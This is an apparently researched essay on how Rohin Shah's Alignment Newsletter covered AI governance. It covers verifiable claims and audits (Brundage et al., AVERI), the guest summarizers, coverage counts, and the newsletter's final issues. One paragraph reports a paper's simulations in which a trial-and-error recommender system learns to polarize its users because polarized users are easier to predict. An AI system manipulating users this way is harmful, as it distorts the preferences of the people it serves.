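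Her last case was the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which 42 countries adopted in May 2019. The OECD opened a policy observatory the following February to help countries put the principles into practice. Cussins Newman was impressed that they had attracted so much support when people were constantly talking about countries competing over AI. Shah placed all three cases in a period when companies and governments had produced many principles and were only starting to act on them.

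### How outsiders could check a company's claims

Miles Brundage and colleagues (2020) tried to help with that step in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. The report grew partly out of a workshop in April 2019 and had authors from 30 organizations, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University. CSER's *Towards Trustworthy AI* explained that developers needed ways to demonstrate responsible behavior because ethics principles and codes of conduct had their limits. A company can publish principles and break them unobserved. Haydn Belfield, a project manager at the centre, told the *Financial Times*, in remarks that CSER republished, that the group wanted to know whether developers "were really keeping to them".

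The report proposed that developers make verifiable claims, which are statements about their systems or conduct that outsiders can check. A statement that a hiring program makes errors equally often for men and women on a named test could qualify, if someone outside the company can run the test, but "We take fairness seriously" would not.

Brundage and colleagues proposed ten mechanisms for making claims easier to check. Four are institutional and work on developers' incentives:

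- independent auditors examine AI systems;
- developers publish incidents, so that others can avoid the same mistakes;
- "red teams" deliberately look for ways in which a system could fail or do harm;
- companies pay outsiders bounties for finding bias or safety problems.

Belfield thought that bounties could catch problems earlier, though the report's authors cautioned that they do not free developers of responsibility.

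Three mechanisms concern software. Developers would keep audit trails, as is common in other safety-critical industries, and researchers would improve interpretability, the study of what happens inside a system. Better tools for privacy-preserving machine learning would let people work with sensitive data without exposing it. The last three concern hardware: secure chips for machine learning, precise measurement of the computing power a project uses, and funding for academics to buy enough computing power to test industry's claims.

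Suppose a lab promises to get an outside review before it trains any model with more than a certain amount of computing power. Today, an outsider might have to trust the lab's own account of how much it used. Precise measurement would produce a figure for each training run, and secure hardware could make that figure harder to falsify. An audit trail would show whether the lab had split one large run into several small ones. An independent auditor could then check these records in confidence and tell the public whether the lab kept its promise, without revealing how it trained the model.

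This would show only that the lab did what it said it would do, not that the model is safe. But that is what a regulator would need to enforce Shah's rule of five person-years of safety analysis. Verifiable claims are therefore most useful for the kind of rule that Shah thought could work even if there is only one attempt at alignment. They could also help against races, because a company has less reason to cut corners if it can see that its rivals aren't cutting them.

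The newsletter covered the report in *Alignment Newsletter* #97, under the title "Improving Verifiability in AI Development". A guest summarizer credited as Flo went through all ten mechanisms and described them as far from a complete solution. Flo was not confident that every one would work, but was excited to see companies and policymakers try them, because early trials would reveal faults while there was still time to fix them. Flo also saw a danger of lock-in. If nobody was going to revise the first version, it might be better to wait until the mechanisms were watertight. Flo expected regular red-teaming and interpretability research to be especially useful, because people who often see systems fail are more likely to keep safety in mind.

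Shah wrote that he loved large collaborations that simply listed the ways to achieve a goal, because so many people were more likely to have left something out on purpose than by oversight. His reasoning has some merit, but they may not all have looked for gaps in the whole report. According to a note in it, some authors contributed to only one section, and most did not necessarily endorse all of it.

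His reservation was more fundamental. In ordinary life, he trusted people because he believed they wanted the same outcome he did, whether from conviction or because of their incentives. He wondered how far this could work for AI. If researchers produced compelling evidence that an algorithm was likely to cause an existential catastrophe, he could trust everyone to avoid it without inspecting their computers, as long as they all wanted to avoid the catastrophe more than they wanted the algorithm's benefits.

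That would take far fewer resources than auditing every lab, but it requires evidence that convinces everyone, including a developer that stands to gain a great deal and believes its own version is safe. If the evidence is ambiguous, developers who fully share the goal can still disagree about what is dangerous.

Brundage has since made auditing his main work. He left his job as OpenAI's senior advisor for AGI readiness and became the founding executive director of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an independent non-profit. In April 2026 he discussed AVERI's vision of independent audits for advanced AI companies with Alan Rozenshtein of the legal publication *Lawfare*, in the Scaling Laws podcast episode *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (2026). They also talked about weaknesses in two state laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New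 York's RAISE Act.

In 2020, Brundage and colleagues asked for a task force to study how such audits might work and who would pay for them. Six years later, AI companies still faced less rigorous outside scrutiny than food producers or companies that publish financial accounts. Publishing more information is only a partial solution, because companies have legitimate reasons to keep many security details secret, and only experts can interpret those details.

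AVERI also wants auditors to examine whole organizations instead of one model at a time. An auditor who only tests a finished model learns little about how well the company protects it from theft, which worrying results the staff decided to ignore, or what they used it for before release.

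## Who wrote the policy entries and how coverage changed

The bylines suggest that Shah wrote almost all of the entries on governance papers himself, although his training was technical and he had a team of guest summarizers by 2020. One of them, Flo, summarized the report on verifiable claims that year.

### A team that came and went

Shah was the only writer until autumn 2018, when Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks started contributing summaries. By April 2019 they were together spending 2 to 5 hours on each issue, but Shah still couldn't keep up. He published only every two weeks that summer, and in his August call for contributors he told potential recruits that they would probably be the reason the newsletter became weekly again. He took on six people, and the newsletter returned to a weekly schedule. By 2021 he had forgotten about the slower summer and was puzzled that he was at issue #145,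 not the #157 he expected after three years of weekly emails.

In his three-year retrospective, Shah counted nine people besides himself who could in theory contribute. Over half had stopped writing summaries, and the rest wrote only occasionally. He didn't think the recruitment had failed. Training people had been even easier than he expected, the newsletter took less of his time, and most recruits wrote a fair number of good summaries before they drifted away. He would have had to recruit new people every so often to keep this going, and he chose not to because the newsletter was becoming one about his own views and covered less material than before. He was still willing to take on anyone who would commit to about 20 summaries up front.

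### What the guests wrote about

The guests mostly summarized technical work and forecasting. In *Alignment Newsletter* #94, Zach wrote about teaching machines by imitation. Nicholas wrote a highlight for #105 on the growth of the world economy since 10,000 BCE. In #118, Asya summarized a report on how much computing power it would take to match the human brain, while Shah summarized the two governance pieces, Dafoe's essay and the Critch podcast. Shah also summarized Cussins Newman's paper in #115, Critch's essay in #128 and *Solving for X?* in #138.

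The pattern was the same in late 2021. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Alignment Newsletter Podcast* includes the text of several issues from that period, in which Robert wrote about a failure of language models and Sudhanshu about when such models might reach human level. Zach came closest to governance in #169, where he covered a paper on recommender systems that learn by trial and error. Its simulations showed that such a system can learn to polarize its users early on, because polarized users are easier to predict. Regulators might well care about this, but Zach's opinion was about the mathematics and the experiment. He was most surprised that the manipulative systems did no better than a crude one that left users' preferences alone.

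Flo's entry in #97 is therefore an exception. It was on the report by Brundage and colleagues, one of the most ambitious governance works the newsletter covered. Guests may have written other policy entries in 2019 and 2020, when most of them were active, but there is little sign that any specialized in governance. Shah had hoped that more writers would bring more opinions, but this seems to have happened only occasionally in the policy section.

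### A sample by year

The sample below covers 17 issues. The counts include works that Shah listed in the policy section or highlighted as governance work, but not job advertisements or other notices. The counts for #55, #97, #128 and #138 are minimums.

| Year | Issues in the sample | Policy entries | Highlights | Other summaries | Links and referrals | Written by guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
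| 2018 | One from April, #3, #22, #23 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2019 | #55 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2020 | #94, #97, #115, #118, #128 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2021 | #138, #149, #162, #163, #168, #169, #170 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The sample isn't random. Shah built #55 around governance, so it doesn't represent an ordinary week in 2019, and he devoted all of #163 to a single mathematical theory. The fairest comparison is probably between the April 2018 issue, which had four policy entries, and #168 to #170, from the last months of 2021, which had one in total.

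The early entries were more numerous but much less informative. Of the eight from 2018, two were bare links, three sent readers to *Import AI*, and one was the recommendation of Dafoe's research agenda, which Shah did not summarize. The other two covered the OpenAI Charter and a podcast with Dafoe and Jessica Cussins, who later wrote the paper on decision points as Cussins Newman. Shah (2018) described the podcast in one sentence in *Alignment Newsletter #23*. He listed topics such as races between developers, job losses, and whether the lack of regulation in the United States might reduce public trust, but not what either guest thought about them. By contrast, his only policy summary in #168 was well over 600 words long.

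The 21 works came from a small group. Dafoe wrote or took part in three, Critch was responsible for two, and OpenAI or its staff contributed to three more.

Issue titles are another rough measure. Shah's early issues had only a number or a date, but from #54 onward he gave them descriptive titles. In Shah's index, four of those 120 titles are plainly about governance. Two are from 2019 (#55 and #61), one from December 2020 (#128) and one from February 2021 (#138). None of the 35 later issues has such a title. This measure misses #118, which had Dafoe's essay as its first highlight, because its title, "Risks, solutions, and prioritization in a world with many AI systems", doesn't sound like it is about governance.

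Counting only the policy section has a similar drawback, because Shah sometimes filed relevant work elsewhere. In #115, he put a paper by John-Clark Levin and colleagues under forecasting. They argued that once there is a clear path to human-level AI, governments may invest in it on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and researchers' openness could quickly give way to secrecy.

Issue #94 had no policy section, but its forecasting section included a post on why scientists share their results. The post modeled research groups racing to make a discovery. If sharing information speeds up every group equally, it doesn't change who is likely to win, so they may as well share. If sharing would help some groups more than others, those that would fall behind withhold their results, and then everyone else does too. This might be good for safety, because a developer could share safety research without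 losing its lead while withholding research on how to make systems more capable. Shah enjoyed the post and thought that anyone who wanted to change how open a field is should first understand these incentives. The post addressed the same problem as the Partnership on AI's dinner, which he had covered as policy a year earlier.

### Why Shah chose fewer works

The changes Shah described in the retrospective affected the whole newsletter, and he did not say that he had lost interest in governance. He had moved toward summaries he called "explanations", and sometimes gave a whole issue to one subject. An "advertisement", his term for the other kind of summary, states a problem and the results so that readers can decide whether to open the paper. An explanation also gives the key insights, with examples and definitions of jargon, so that readers don't have to open it.

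Shah had also become more selective, so longer summaries did not necessarily mean longer emails. At the end of the first year he was still confused about much of alignment, and his views seemed to change wildly every couple of months. They settled soon afterward, and by 2021 he was working out details within a fairly firm framework. He therefore had stronger opinions about what alignment researchers needed to know, and he admitted that choosing papers partly to fit his own views made the newsletter a worse overview of the field than before.

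These choices probably reduced coverage of governance more than coverage of most other topics. An advertisement for a long policy report takes a few minutes to write, but explaining the report requires understanding it well, and Shah had warned readers in #138 that he had no experience in governance research. The two policy entries from the second half of 2021 are consistent with this argument, but the sample is too small to confirm it, and Shah never made the argument himself.

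Shah had renamed the section "AI Governance" by *Alignment Newsletter* #162, in which he summarized a post by Jasmine Wang about a dispute in biology. Researchers had modified bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets, and a US advisory board on biosecurity unanimously recommended that they withhold key details of the method. The World Health Organization argued for full publication, saying that it would be better for science and that it would be too hard to set up a way to share the details only with researchers who had a legitimate need for them. Many flu researchers agreed to stop such work until the dispute was settled. The board eventually reversed its position, and the paper came out.

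Wang thought an independent board could improve such decisions, because scientists are under pressure to publish and may lack secret information that the board can see. But such a board may not exist when it is needed, since the United States created its own only after the anthrax attacks of 2001. Wang concluded that the AI community should set up its own institution instead of depending on a government. Shah found the lessons plausible but disagreed with the conclusion. He expected most of the risk to come from companies, and thought a community institution would be much worse at binding them and would know less than one led by a state. This is consistent with his earlier wish for a board with legal powers over Google. His objection is also an argument about policy, so he could still engage directly with governance questions.

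The entry in #168 was more technical. In *Truthful AI*, Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) proposed that society should expect AI systems to be "narrowly truthful", which means avoiding statements they could feasibly have recognized as unacceptably likely to be false. A narrowly truthful system may express uncertainty or refuse to answer. Evans and colleagues preferred this standard to honesty because an honest system only has to report what it believes, and its beliefs may be wrong.

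Shah explained that an evaluator might apply the standard by first deciding whether a statement was too likely to be false, and then whether the system had been negligent in making it, perhaps by comparing the system with similar ones. He also described how a user could check a doubtful answer by asking the system for its evidence, or by asking it whether an investigation would find the answer deceptive. He mentioned that an institution created to enforce truthfulness might end up enforcing a political agenda, but his only sentence on the proposed governance mechanisms referred readers to the section of the paper that discussed them. Readers had to go to the paper to learn who would set the standard or what would happen to a company that broke it.

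### Who was reading

Few readers opened the papers. The newsletter grew from 889 subscribers in April 2019 to 2,443 two years later, with no further publicity of its own after the initial announcement. Other people had helped it grow. In July 2018 it gained 112 subscribers in a week, one of its biggest early jumps, after Brundage tweeted about his favorite newsletters. That may have brought in some policy readers.

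Over the same two years, the share of subscribers who opened a typical issue fell from just over 50% to about 39%, and the share who clicked on a link fell from 10–15% to about 4%. Because the list had grown, the number of people opening each issue still roughly doubled, from about 450 to 950, while the number clicking hardly changed, at about 100. Shah thought that people might need to click less now that he explained more, and that including fewer items gave him fewer chances to interest them. Most readers saw only the summary of a governance paper, so what Shah left out mattered more than it had in 2018.

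Shah's warning not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of people's work applies especially here. He said it would be a poor guide even for someone who deferred to him completely, because he was often wrong about how important a paper was by his own standards.

### The last issues

Shah published #171 in January 2022. It had no policy entries, but its news section included a notice that NIST was accepting comments, until a deadline, on its plans for a framework for managing AI risk. The notice gave an email contact for readers who wanted to help with a response. This was a chance to influence standards of the sort that Cihon had recommended three years earlier.

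The newsletter then stopped for more than five months. In May 2022 it still had over 2,600 subscribers, and Shah was still writing most of it. He returned in July with #172, apologized, and said he had been very busy and a bit tired of writing it. He meant to continue but couldn't promise an issue every week.

That issue was a list of opportunities that readers could still apply for, and its main governance item was an advertisement for a new director of CSER. Later that month, #173 advertised jobs at GovAI and on DeepMind's governance team, and a technology policy fellowship run by the funder Open Philanthropy. It summarized no governance research, but it included a paper by Laura Weidinger and colleagues that classified the social harms of language models. Shah filed that paper under technical alignment. He published no further issues.

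Readers who want governance news can now turn to Friedland's *policy.ai*, to Transformer, which has a policy section and a weekly briefing, or to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, a weekly for non-technical readers. Broader roundups also cover governance. In *Import AI 421*, Clark discussed a paper on the technical tools needed to slow or stop AI progress, and in *AI #173* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed Anthropic's policy proposals.
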